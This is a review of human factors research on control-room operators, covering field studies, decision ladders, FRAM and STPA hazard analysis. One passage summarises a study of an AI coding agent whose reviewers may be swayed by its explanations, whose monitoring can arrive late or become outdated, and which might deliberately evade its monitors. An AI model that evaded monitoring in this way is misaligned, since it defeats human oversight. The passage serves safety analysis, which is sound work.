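Plants are busiest when they change state. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, observed five crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for 40 hours: 12 during a reactor shutdown, 6 during start-up tests, 6 during start-up and 16 in simulator training. They used three fixed cameras in the control room, a recorder in each licensed operator's pocket and four analysts who each watched one person. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design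 and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, report about 24 hours of control-room observation and many of the same events, so the two papers should probably count as one body of evidence.

During the shutdown, the foreman visited the workstations of the reactor operator and the secondary circuit operator nearly 40 times in two hours. Officially, the foreman stands at a desk and reads the procedure aloud while the two operators carry out each instruction. The procedures also conflicted. The shutdown schedule called for instrument tests immediately after the reactor tripped at 23:30, but the test procedure required the reactor to be cold, which takes at least six hours.

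The supervisor allowed the tests to begin early, and alarms filled the control room. The alarm system could not suppress signals based on whether the plant was starting up, running or shutting down. After two hours the supervisor stopped the tests under pressure from the crew, tried again later, and gave up after another hour. The only way to silence the ringing was to intervene inside an equipment rack, which was a violation. Carvalho and colleagues think it would clearly have helped, since the reactor had already tripped and the alarms were a nuisance.

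The automation used the same signals as the alarms, and the tests were causing it to block important systems, including the one that removes heat from the reactor. The reactor operator said nobody could tell whether the stoppages came from the test or from "a real problem at the plant". Silencing the alarms would have made it easier for the operators to think, but they still would not have known what was causing the stoppages.

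Operators' informal knowledge can be less reliable than the paperwork, as it was when the crew needed a boiler during the same shutdown. The previous shift had tested boiler 1, and a closed work permit showed it as available, but the foreman would say only that it was "theoretically" available. The operator responsible for the auxiliary panels had heard about a scaffold beside it and decided to start boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested. Boiler 2 failed to start. The supervisor sent the operator to look, and half an hour later the crew learned that the scaffold was no obstacle, so a program that used only the work permits would have been right to choose boiler 1.

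But later, during start-up, an auxiliary tank was leaking water, which could have led to an automatic shutdown. The control room had no alarm window for the tank's level, only a strip chart on an auxiliary panel, so a program watching only the instruments could easily have missed the leak. A field operator walking round the plant noticed it and telephoned. The two incidents suggest that monitoring software needs a way to receive what people have seen or heard outside the control room, and that operators need a quick way to check those reports, though they don't establish a rule about whom to trust.

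### Two hospital systems

Hospital staff sometimes use workarounds that defeat a safety check. In barcode medication systems, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software confirms that they match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround by shadowing nurses and using interviews, staff meetings and override records from a group of five hospitals. Staff had fixed copies of patients' barcodes to carts, scanners and door frames, and some nurses carried several patients' scanned medicines on one cart.

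The study lists 31 types of cause, many of them mundane, such as smudged or torn barcodes, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, flat batteries and unreliable wireless connections. Many of the workarounds began as ways to get medicine to a patient when the equipment did not work. But a barcode on a door frame still scans when the wrong patient is in the bed, and the record then looks the same as one from a proper check, just as the pump operators' acknowledgement looked like an inspection. Replacing the wristbands and batteries would probably help more than repeating the rule.

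Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, needed unplanned work of a different kind. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate which emergency department patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or are likely to develop it. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the results on a tablet and telephones the emergency doctor about those at high risk, and the doctor decides what to do. A diagram of this process would show the nurse only as a link that passes alerts to the doctor.

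*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes the extra work the nurses did to act on the model's scores. They phoned doctors about patients they had not examined, based on a score for which the model could provide no explanation. In the professional hierarchy, nurses do not usually prompt doctors' diagnoses. So the nurses read the patient's chart first to have something clinical to say. They also learned when a call would be unwelcome and how to put things to particular doctors. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mends the disruption that a new technology causes to existing ways of working.

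Without this work, the model might have been just as accurate but much less useful. The work also makes it harder to evaluate the model alone. A hospital that installed the same software but sent the alerts straight to doctors' phones would have a different system. A manager who looked only at the time between an alert and a call might even try to eliminate the minutes the nurse spent reading the chart.

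Designers should remove the need for the door-frame barcode, but allot time and staff to the nurse's preparation. Both can look like delay or deviation in a record, and observers had to watch and ask questions on the wards to tell them apart.

### Traffic, power grids and a mine

Recent work covers more kinds of control room, though much of it relies less on observation. *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024) compared Swedish air traffic control, vessel traffic services and train traffic management. The researchers worked with operators in each field to choose one challenging but not extraordinary situation and model it as a sequence of perceptions, decisions and actions over time.

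Between general monitoring of the traffic and dealing with a particular vehicle, the researchers identified a level of work in which the operator follows a developing situation, which they call a process-in-focus. Operators in all three fields had trouble shifting between general monitoring and these processes. A warning sign may be visible on the screen while the operator is attending to something else, and the automation may not be sensitive enough to detect it. Adding a conflict detector does not guarantee that somebody will attend to the conflict it finds. The same study mentions that Swedish train controllers can have the system set several switches in a row automatically, but mostly leave the function off because it interferes with how far ahead they are planning. Counting installed functions would therefore overestimate how much automation is in use.

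Power-grid operators now receive AI advice. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on observation at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, describes people assembling information from many separate systems, often in a hurry because conditions have departed from the forecast. TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, but an operator who knows why a recommendation won't work that day can't enter that information into the tool.

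*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) used interviews and questionnaires to study control rooms in the electricity system, mainly those that run transmission grids. The results indicate that a more volatile grid has shifted operators' tasks from monitoring to action, and that automation is expected to make the work more passive again. These findings describe work as disclosed, meaning what people say about their work, and the one about automation is a forecast. The Canadian studies also suggest caution about the word "monitoring", since people may describe a shift as passive even when they spent it rearranging displays and investigating unusual readings.

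At an underground mine that began introducing automated loaders in 2022, researchers interviewed ten staff, five of them control room operators, and spent three days on site. The loader system gave visual alerts but no audible alarms. Operators kept track of the situation partly from the screens and partly by talking to colleagues, particularly at handover. Three days at one mine is a small sample, but a program that logged only on-screen activity would have missed those conversations.

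### Turning observations into a model

Task analysis, the traditional way of organising field notes into a model, breaks a job into steps and lists what each one requires. This loses much of what is interesting in the notes. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Roth, O'Hara and colleagues, 2020), a report for the NRC, gives four reasons why the method is not enough for supervisory control. Task analysis concentrates on visible activity, although much of the operator's work is now thinking. It tends to describe how designers and trainers believe people should do the task. It explains little about what makes a situation difficult, apart from shortage of time or too many things happening at once. It also suits planned work better than unanticipated events.

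Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods intended to fill these gaps and supplement ordinary task analysis. The analyst tries to find out what people know, what they look for and how they decide. In one widely used method, the critical decision interview, the operator chooses a difficult incident that they handled personally and describes what happened. The interviewer goes back over the account to establish the order of events and find the points where the operator could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the operator noticed, what they were trying to achieve, whether they considered anything else and whether they had seen something similar before. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced colleague would have done.

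After each observation period, Carvalho and colleagues asked the shift supervisors very similar questions. They then coded each incident by what triggered it, any new information, who raised the problem, who was involved, the goal and the reason for it, the options and their consequences, and how long the decision took. In the boiler case, the new information was the scaffold and the main options were the two boilers. The coding makes incidents comparable, but Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that they frequently had to infer the reason and mostly had to infer the options and consequences, so a table of options can contain a good deal of the analyst's own reasoning.

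Cognitive work analysis starts with the work rather than the worker. Its developers, chiefly the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and later Vicente, wanted designs that would still help in situations nobody had foreseen. The analyst first describes the plant's purposes and physical means, which stay the same whoever is on shift, and then what must be done to control it. Later stages cover the available strategies, how people and machines share the work, and the skills each person needs.

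The second stage uses a diagram called the decision ladder. One side goes up from an alert to a judgement about what matters, and the other goes down from that judgement to action. A newcomer with no shortcuts might handle the low-flow alarm from the chemical plant as follows.

| Step | What the operator has to settle | Low-flow alarm on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Does something need attention? | The alarm sounds |
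| Observe | What are the readings? | Flow, motor current, valve positions, time since the pump started |
| Identify | What state is the plant in? | A blocked strainer, a closed valve, a faulty sensor or a cold start |
| Evaluate | What is at stake, and which goal comes first? | Protecting the pump or keeping up production |
| Define the task | What state should the plant be in? | The standby pump running and this one stopped |
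| Plan | Which steps will achieve that? | Start the standby pump, check its flow, stop this one, send a colleague |
| Act | | Carry out the steps |

Experienced operators seldom work through every step. They can jump directly from one piece of knowledge to another, which analysts call a *leap*. For example, an operator who has just started the pump from cold hears the alarm and knows at once that the task is to wait a minute and watch the flow, without identifying a cause or weighing any goals. A *shunt* starts from an activity rather than a piece of knowledge. While looking at the readings, the operator sees the flow drop in a way that always means a blocked strainer, and goes straight to the steps for changing pumps.

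Each shortcut depends on a cue, which the analyst has to write down when using the ladder. For the leap, the cue is that the pump started from cold less than a minute ago. The analyst can then ask what happens if the strainer is blocked on a cold start, when the cue is present but the usual explanation is wrong. Suppose that low flow begins to damage the pump after four minutes, and that a colleague needs two minutes to get there and stop it. If the operator waits one minute before sending the colleague, there is one minute to spare. But if an AI adviser holds the alarm for 90 seconds before showing it, the same wait means the colleague arrives too late to prevent damage. The adviser's designers could shorten the hold, or display the time since the pump started so that the operator doesn't wait a full minute after an alarm that is already late.

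The ladder describes what has to be done without specifying who does it, so it can also include software. Roth and colleagues reproduce a ladder for an automatic controller in a petrochemical plant. Software that reports "probable cold start, no action needed" has already done the observing and identifying, so the operator can start partway through the ladder. This saves time if the software is right, but if it is wrong, the operator has to go back to the readings, and the display should make that easy.

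A ladder can show that a shortcut exists and what would make it fail. It doesn't include probabilities, and it includes times only if someone adds them, so a designer who wants to know how often operators take the shortcut needs other evidence.

### The limits of watching

Serious events are too rare for an observer to count on seeing one. If a fault occurs once a year on average at a plant that runs continuously, the chance of it happening during 200 hours of observation is about 2%. Lundberg and colleagues ruled out observation for this reason, even though the situations they wanted to study were not extreme. The Brazilian team used the simulator to study accident scenarios. Field studies are therefore strongest on ordinary work, and using them to predict behaviour in an emergency is extrapolation.

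Field observations also reveal little about how common a habit is. The Canadian researchers observed similar strategies at plants with different equipment, which is good evidence that the strategies are not peculiar to one control room, but it doesn't show the proportion of shifts on which an operator moves an alarm limit. Even if nobody in a random sample of 27 operators had a habit, up to about 10% of all operators might still have it. Koppel and colleagues needed the hospital's records to find that nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted. Alarm logs can supply similar counts for control rooms, but not the reasons for what operators did.

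Observers may also change what they observe. The Brazilian analysts had got to know the operators informally beforehand, and the crews seemed to speak freely. Two shifts discussed how to restart a cooling circuit that the automation had blocked. They could open a breaker to bypass the interlock, which was a violation, or lower the pressure by hand. The foreman joked about cheating "the big brother". This openness is reassuring, but the analysts could not know what the crews chose not to discuss in front of them. Operating theatre staff also had a visitor when they assured their laser supervisor that everyone followed the rules, which may have affected what they said.

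Observers cannot see some of the work, even when they are patient and the control room cooperates. Woods and Hollnagel recall a team that watched nuclear operators handle simulated faults in the year after Three Mile Island. In several simulations, an operator walked over to the reactor displays at the right moment, and the observers could not tell what had prompted it. When asked, the operators gave only vague answers.

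## Modelling work as linked functions with FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) includes the other jobs under way at the time of an alarm, which often determine how soon the operator gets to it. A decision ladder leaves these jobs out, since it follows one operator through one alarm. In FRAM, the analyst describes the work as a set of *functions* (activities that people, machines or organisations carry out) and records what each function needs from the others.

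FRAM builds on Hollnagel's view of variability, in which people's everyday adjustments are the source of both good and bad results. Most variations are harmless, but several ordinary ones can occasionally combine into a large effect. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with resonance in physics.

### How to build a model

*Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler, 2022) describes four steps in FRAM analysis. The analyst identifies the functions, describes how each one's output varies, works out how the variations combine, and decides how to monitor or manage them.

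Each function has a name that starts with a verb, such as "check the level", and up to six aspects. The definitions and questions below come from *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015). The last column applies them to the tank that overflows 20 minutes after a fault.

| Aspect | Meaning | A question to ask | "Check the level" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it changes | What sets this off? | The high-level alarm |
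| Output | The result | Who uses it? | Confirmation that the level is too high |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | What do you do if it isn't? | The tank display is working |
| Resource | People, equipment or material that it needs or uses up | What do you do without them? | An operator |
| Control | What supervises or regulates it | Do unofficial habits play a part? | The alarm procedure |
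| Time | Any time limits | What happens if you are late? | Finish by minute 18, because the valve takes 2 minutes |

Beginners may confuse inputs with preconditions. The alarm that prompts the operator to check the level is an input. A working display is a precondition, since it allows the check but doesn't prompt it.

Two functions are linked when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. The usual software, the FRAM Model Visualiser, draws each function as a hexagon with an aspect at each corner, and marks any aspect that the analyst has not fully described. These gaps are often the most useful part of a first draft. For example, if a procedure needs a free operator but no function frees one, the analyst can ask the control room how that happens. The analyst also has to limit the size of the model, and so treats the functions at its edge as stable *background* functions.

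The analyst then rates each output for timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and for precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). The effect of a variation depends on which aspect of the next function it reaches. A late input delays that function, whereas a late control may leave it running on time under an old rule. A function can also absorb a variation, for example when an operator double-checks a doubtful reading.

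The finished model contains every link that could become active. An *instantiation* contains only the links that are active under particular conditions, such as a night shift with one operator absent.

### The tank, modelled twice

Suppose the tank's designers have moved the high-level alarm to minute 4 to allow for slow responses. The procedure has four functions: an engineer sets the alarm limit, the alarm system raises the alarm, the operator checks the level, and the operator closes the inlet valve.

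An analyst who spends some shifts in the control room finds a fifth function, which is running the rest of the plant. The early alarm goes off during every planned fill, so operators raise its limit beforehand and use it as a reminder that the tank is nearly full, much as operators did at the Canadian nuclear plants. When it sounds, they first bring their current job to a safe stopping point. They don't quite trust the level reading, so they radio a colleague to check the gauge on the tank.

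| Output | Function that uses it | Aspect | In the procedure | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm limit | Raise the alarm | Control | Yes | Yes |
| Alarm | Check the level | Input | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmed high level | Close the inlet valve | Input | Yes | Yes |
| Planned fill | Set the alarm limit | Input | No | Yes |
| Current job at a safe stopping point | Check the level | Precondition | No | Yes |
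| Colleague free to read the gauge | Check the level | Resource | No | Yes |
| Alarm | Run the rest of the plant | Time | No | Yes |

All four links that exist only in practice start or end at the function of running the rest of the plant, which the procedure omits.

On a normal day, the alarm sounds at minute 4, the operator takes 3 minutes to reach a stopping point, the colleague takes 3 minutes to read the gauge, and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close. The valve is shut at minute 12, 8 minutes before the tank would overflow. Now suppose nobody lowered the limit after the last fill, so the alarm sounds at minute 8. The operator needs 6 minutes to reach a stopping point, and the colleague, who is further away, needs 5 to read the gauge. The valve closes at minute 21, a minute after the tank began to overflow.

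Any two of these delays would have left at least a minute to spare. The operator's response took 11 minutes, well within the 14 the designers allowed, so an audit of response times would have found nothing wrong. The delays may also share a cause, because a busy shift makes people forget the limit, lengthens their jobs and keeps their colleagues away from the tank. If an AI adviser held the alarm back for 3 minutes, the late alarm and either of the other delays would be enough to cause an overflow.

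The cheapest repair is probably a separate reminder for planned fills. Operators would then have no reason to touch the alarm limit.

### Intensive care and an oil platform

Clay-Williams and colleagues used FRAM to examine two draft guidelines before hospitals introduced them. In Denmark, an intensive care unit and a medical ward disagreed about when patients were ready to move between them. Doctors and nurses from both, along with a quality manager, spent 90 minutes building a model of nine functions. The guideline was mainly meant to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move, but none of the functions served that purpose. Many functions also depended on a joint meeting at short notice, which the clinicians decided was unrealistic.

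The Australian guideline was a traffic-light plan for managing intensive care beds. One of the researchers modelled the text alone and found 22 functions, many with outputs that no other function used. The plan included no step for telling surgeons when the unit had spare capacity. After discussion with the clinicians, the researchers added the missing functions and merged duplicates, which left 20. The clinicians also dropped a daily planning meeting that had too many dependencies to be practical.

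The exercise found real problems in two guidelines that had looked ready for use. But neither case compared it with an ordinary review meeting or measured whether staff followed the revised guideline. Clay-Williams and colleagues say that the real work took place in the discussions, and that FRAM was a tool to support them. The models also relied on work as disclosed, meaning what people said they did.

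*Analysing the interactions and complexities of the operations in the production area* (França, Hollnagel and Praetorius, 2022), a study of an offshore oil platform, relied more on observation. The researchers visited five times, in different months, and observed a different crew each time. Managers did not allow questions during the work, so the researchers interviewed volunteers after their 12-hour shifts. Operators, offshore experts and FRAM specialists then checked the 27-function model.

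Five functions tended to finish too late. Two of them, monitoring the control-room screens and checking instruments out on the plant, were also imprecise. Monitoring sometimes depends on these checks, because when a reading on the screen looks wrong, the control-room operator radios a colleague outside to read the instrument directly. The colleague may find it hard to reach or broken. Salt, wear and knocks damage the instruments, and in one case a scaffolder had screwed a tube into a level meter. Software that ranks alarms using the same instruments would be affected by the same errors, without a colleague outside to check the readings.

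The daily inspection was another function that often ran late, because operators had too much else to do. One operator described it as the time when he "feels" the plant. The model links the inspection to noticing leaks, strange noises and equipment behaving oddly, but a manager who saw only a late checklist might miss this and want to shorten the round. França and colleagues rate timing in words, so "too late" could mean two minutes or two hours, and a designer could not set an alarm from these ratings.

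### When automation takes over a function

A FRAM function describes an activity without fixing who performs it, so an analyst can reassign it to a machine and see which links change. Researchers in a European project did this for air traffic control, modelling current work and then examining two future scenarios. Under medium automation, planned for 2035, the system proposes solutions to traffic conflicts and the controller chooses one. Under full automation, planned for 2050, the system decides and the controller supervises.

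Moving from the first scenario to the second transferred eleven functions to the machine, including evaluating solutions, deciding on them and talking to aircraft. Under medium automation, choosing between solutions also keeps the controller informed about the traffic and the uncertainties. Under full automation, the controller receives the updated traffic picture but not the options the system considered or the reasons for its choice. The system may also work at a different pace from the controller, who could then be judging a solution with information from a different moment.

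The researchers then removed the automatic conflict detection. The controller had to survey the traffic, work out a solution and survey the traffic again in case it had changed, repeating several steps within a single decision. This makes Bainbridge's worry about takeover more specific by identifying the information a controller would have to recover. But nobody does this work yet, so the model describes work as imagined, and its results are hypotheses to test in a simulator.

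*The FRAM-IA to Understand and Assess Distributed Cognition and Control* (Adriaensen and Zurawska, 2025) extends the method to cases where an operator intervenes in automation. It adds an interdependence analysis layer to the usual model to examine how people and machines share control of the functions. In its two examples, a pilot takes manual control when the autopilot becomes unsafe, and an operator presses the emergency stop on an industrial robot. These cases show that the approach is feasible, but they do not show how well people take over in practice.

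For the tank, the analyst would ask who else could perform each function and what they would need. The operator can close the inlet valve if the automatic control fails, and a colleague might be able to close it by hand. Taking over the level check is harder if the only reading comes through the AI adviser. A plan for the operator to take over therefore has to cover both the action and the functions that supply the information for it.

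AI also challenges the usual FRAM assumption that technology varies little compared with people. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) had to drop this assumption in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they modelled an AI agent that writes software inside the company that developed it. Their model has six functions, including the agent's work, human review of its code and automated monitoring.

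They identify problems that can occur without any component failing. The reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with the code, which can lead even a careful reviewer to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. The monitoring result may arrive after the company has accepted the change. An upgrade to the agent can also make the monitoring out of date overnight.

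Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that they modelled work as imagined. They also note that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions. An AI that deliberately avoided its monitors would violate that assumption, so a FRAM model that shows no problem is not evidence against deliberate evasion.

### Simulation and automatic drafting

A FRAM diagram doesn't include probabilities, so it doesn't show how often delays will coincide. Suppose each of the three tank delays affects one shift in ten. If they are independent, all three coincide on one shift in a thousand. If a busy shift causes all of them, they could coincide on one shift in ten, but the diagram would be the same.

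Some users want to calculate with their models. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Intention*, Slater applies FRAM to the brain and proposes varying one function at a time to see how the whole process changes. Slater and Rees Hill, the original developer of the Visualiser, have worked on attaching probabilities to functions and setting limits on how much variation each can tolerate before it fails or a backup starts. They say that human factors specialists mostly consider the numbers unnecessary, while engineers may not take the method seriously without them.

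The engineers' point is reasonable, but the numbers have to be based on data. For the tank, the analyst would need to know how often operators leave the limit raised and whether they do so more often on busy shifts. A simulation built on guesses could still help to compare designs, for instance by showing which delay matters most, but it could not show that the tank overflows less than once a year.

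Two analysts may also use the same FRAM symbols differently. Bots and Adriaensen (2025) encountered this problem while developing the FRAMifier, a browser-based tool with explicit rules for when a function becomes active. The tool uses terms such as "after" and "until" to specify timing that an ordinary FRAM diagram leaves vague. Under these rules, the analyst must decide, for example, whether the tank operator needs both a free colleague and a working display, or only one.

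Language models can now produce the first draft of a FRAM model. *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models* (Slater, 2025) explains how to use one to turn a plain description of a process into a file that opens directly in the Visualiser. Its examples are making tea and preparing a ferry for departure.

In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton used Google Bard to analyse how a hospital patient gets from the emergency department to a CT scan. Bard first listed eight sensible functions but left out how the patient gets to the scanner. It added three more functions when the researchers pointed out the gap. It also left many aspects unconnected after the researchers told it to connect them all.

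When the researchers asked Bard about variation, its answers had a subtler weakness: they were mostly about errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow guidelines. Sujan and colleagues had to supply the trade-offs themselves. For example, an important reason for delay is that radiologists have to balance assessing new requests against reporting on scans already done, and may not want to interrupt a complex case. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also reports weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out whole analyses on their own.

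Bard and the version of ChatGPT that Sujan and colleagues used are now several generations old, and current language models would probably leave fewer gaps. The main problem would remain, because the tank procedure does not show that these particular operators move the alarm limit. A language model given only that procedure will draft the first version of the tank model, perhaps with plausible guesses about the second. An analyst can sensibly use it to draft the procedure's functions and a list of questions, and then take both to the control room.

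### Whether the models are right

Most analysts validate a FRAM model by showing it to experts. This catches obvious mistakes, but the experts may share the analyst's assumptions or be unaware of their own habits. A stronger test is to predict where performance will vary and then watch people work.

Researchers in Finland came close to this with a nuclear emergency procedure. When control rods fail to shut down a reactor, the plant can add boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. Ten participants, mostly procedure writers and simulator trainers, helped model the procedure for this emergency in two group sessions. The researchers then analysed recordings of 13 crews handling the emergency in a simulator.

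The model identified the main sources of variation. One was the time crews took to notice the release of boron, which ranged from 30 seconds to 9 minutes 10 seconds. The model also predicted variation in some functions where the crews differed little. Only six of the 13 crews used the procedure, which the researchers had not expected. The others relied on a more familiar one that contained most of the same steps. Every crew achieved the main goals.

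The practical gain was small. The sessions revealed that two steps did not describe the plant's intended end state, and the researchers found the method laborious. They suggest that nuclear procedures leave less to improve because their writers are already rigorous. That is plausible, but arguably the most important difference between work as prescribed and work as done was the crews' choice of procedure, which the researchers learned about from the recordings.

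Grabbe and colleagues ran a more formal test of an existing FRAM model of a driver overtaking another vehicle. They used signal detection theory to compare the model's predictions with what people did in a driving simulator. This approach counts correct predictions and false alarms separately, so a model can't score well just by predicting variation everywhere. The model had limited power to predict behaviour, and it did not carry over to changed conditions without adaptation. Grabbe and colleagues conclude that such tests are better for calibrating a model than for validating it, meaning that observations can improve the model for one situation but do not justify using it in another.

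It is also unclear whether two teams would produce the same model. Grabbe and colleagues noted in 2022 that formal tests of FRAM's reliability were lacking, and that the model depends directly on which experts take part. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different models from the same documents, and regard this as normal for qualitative methods. Such differences matter less when the model only has to start a discussion, as it did in the hospitals, but they matter a great deal if a company wants to use the model to justify holding back alarms. Before a company does that, two teams should at least model the same work separately and investigate every link that only one of them found.

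### The dispute over Safety-II

FRAM is part of a wider programme that Hollnagel calls Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right. Hollnagel contrasts it with Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. Leveson (2020) rejects this contrast in *Safety III*. After 40 years in safety engineering, Leveson does not recognise Safety-I as a description of what engineers do and calls it a straw man.

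One argument Leveson disputes is Hollnagel's claim that designers end up treating operators as finite automata. Leveson answers that engineers usually assume the opposite, since they count on people to notice and fix what the machine cannot. Both can be true of the same control room, because a designer may rely on the operator's ingenuity in an emergency and still provide an acknowledge button with only one meaning. Somewhat ironically, Slater compares FRAM's functions to Turing machines, which are abstract computers, but warns against taking the comparison too far for people.

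Leveson's objection to the goal of Safety-II is stronger. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant that meets its production quota, which counts as something going right, while its pollution increases. Success can also make people overconfident when the underlying risk has not changed, which is one way a plant drifts towards danger.

The technical criticism of FRAM is that it provides a way to write a specification but not to analyse one. Leveson considers it almost identical to SADT, a diagram notation from the 1960s, and had found no method for deducing safety properties from a FRAM diagram. Leveson also doubts that FRAM could handle a complex system. A specification of the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS had at least 10⁴⁰ possible states, so only a tiny fraction could be simulated. But Leveson admits that she has no experience with FRAM and found no published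 example of its use on a complex real system.

FRAM's users can answer part of this. Grabbe and colleagues describe work from 2015 in which Yang and Tian used model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations, to test a FRAM model against safety requirements. So at least one method of analysis existed before Leveson's paper. However, such a check covers only the links in the diagram, and would pass a model of the tank based on the procedure without finding the raised limit. The platform and air traffic studies are also real examples of complex work, although 27 functions for an oil-treatment area fall far short of a full specification.

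Leveson also argues that FRAM still assumes linear causes, with one event leading to the next. This seems only partly right. The second tank model contains a loop, in which a planned fill changes the limit, the limit changes the alarm, and the alarm signals to the operator when to end the fill. A simple chain of events would miss this loop. But Leveson's example of brakes that fail because of a fluid leak is a good one, because nobody's adjustments explain the leak and FRAM adds little to an ordinary engineering analysis of it.

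Analysts often combine the two approaches. Slater and James Pomeroy applied FRAM to the Challenger space shuttle disaster together with STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's work. Carlucci and colleagues also used both and recommend doing the STPA first. In a 2026 paper, Leveson accepts that people "usually vary their performance for very good reasons" and asks designers to make that variation safe. FRAM is good at finding variations such as the raised alarm limit, but it has no step that requires the analyst to define an overflow as unacceptable, or to derive the rule that the alarm must sound by minute 4 even during a planned fill.

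## Hazard analysis of the operator's role with STPA

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by deciding what must not happen, a step that FRAM lacks. Designers can use STPA before a system exists, when there are no operators to watch or logs to read. It treats both people and software as controllers that act on a model of the process, so the analyst can look for situations in which an operator could reasonably do something dangerous.

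The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a university flight simulator whose rudder pedals often broke, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. The cause was missing feedback. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this movement out, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best solution was to change the software, but an engineer who looked only at the broken pedals might have fitted stronger ones or retrained the pilots.

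### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysis has four steps, and the first is to define losses and hazards. A *loss* is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury, pollution or a halt in production. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In the tank example, the loss could be an injury and the hazard is that the tank overflows. Designers can work to prevent the overflow even though they cannot control who is standing nearby. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get the constraint that the tank must not overflow.

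"The operator is distracted" is only one possible cause of an overflow, so it does not count as a hazard here. An analyst who started from it would probably miss the cases in which an attentive operator lets the tank overflow.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and the feedback each controller receives. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up, so controllers with more authority are placed higher. The loop for the tank and its AI adviser has these links.

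| From | To | What passes along the link |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Inlet valve | Command to open or close |
| Inlet valve | Tank | Flow of liquid |
| Tank | AI adviser | Level reading and high-level alarm |
| AI adviser | Operator | Alarms, ranked and sometimes delayed |
| Operator | AI adviser | Acknowledgements, open displays, command to switch off |
| Tank | Operator | Direct reading from a separate gauge |

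A link in the control structure means only that somebody can send a command or a reading. Leveson and Thomas stress that including a command does not imply it will be followed. Under the tank's procedure, the operator closes the valve after a high-level alarm, but the control structure shows only that the operator can close it. The analyst still has to work out when that might not happen.

The table shows that the operator can switch the adviser off but receives no feedback about which alarms it is holding back, and so has little basis for deciding when to do so.

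It is less obvious whether the adviser's alarms are commands or feedback. By Leveson and Thomas's definitions they are feedback, because the operator has authority over the adviser. In the earlier argument for an operator model, they counted as a form of control, because the adviser can affect the tank only through the operator. The choice makes little difference to the results, since the analyst will find a late alarm either way, as an unsafe action by the adviser if alarms are control, or as a reason the operator did not act if they are feedback.

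### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst identifies when each control action would lead to a hazard. The four possibilities are that the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the tank, the operator has until minute 18 to give the command.

| Type | The operator's command to close the inlet valve |
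|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not close the valve while a fault is filling the tank |
| Given | The operator closes the valve when the level is low and the outlet pump is running |
| Wrong time or order | The operator closes the valve after minute 18 while a fault is filling the tank |
| Wrong duration | The operator releases the button before the valve has shut, if the valve moves only while the button is pressed |

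Closing the valve when the level is low could run the pump dry, but it does not make the tank overflow. Leveson and Thomas say that an unsafe action with no matching hazard may mean the list of hazards is incomplete, so the analyst would add the pump running dry to the list.

Each entry has to specify the real conditions that make the action unsafe, and leave out what the operator believes about them. "The operator does not close the valve because the level seems normal" mixes an unsafe action with one explanation of it, and may stop the analyst from looking for others.

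Analysts include an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it. A float switch may close the valve without the operator, but the switch could be stuck, and the designers would still want the operator to act in time. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts don't judge how likely the operator is to notice. They can rank the results by how serious the loss would be, but the method doesn't estimate likelihood.

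Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. The types cover every way a command can be wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that would make it wrong. For example, nothing in the method would make an analyst think of a planned fill if the design documents didn't mention one.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in many comparisons with older methods of hazard analysis, STPA always found every scenario the older methods found and many more, and cost much less. They are among STPA's main developers, and their handbook deliberately leaves out references, so it is hard to judge how fair the comparisons were. Finding more scenarios also creates more work, because somebody has to deal with each one.

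### What the operator believes

The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a correct command might not work. Leveson and Thomas give an example in which a flight crew leaves a faulty brake computer switched on because the procedure doesn't tell them to turn it off when they receive a fault indication. The crew follows the procedure exactly, so an analyst who assumed that accidents begin with a departure from the rules would overlook this scenario.

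STPA originally offered limited guidance on why people behave as they do. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) extends it to help analysts understand why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person at the time. The extension divides the operator's role into choosing an action, holding beliefs about the process, and updating those beliefs. These beliefs cover the state of the process, how it behaves, and the environment.

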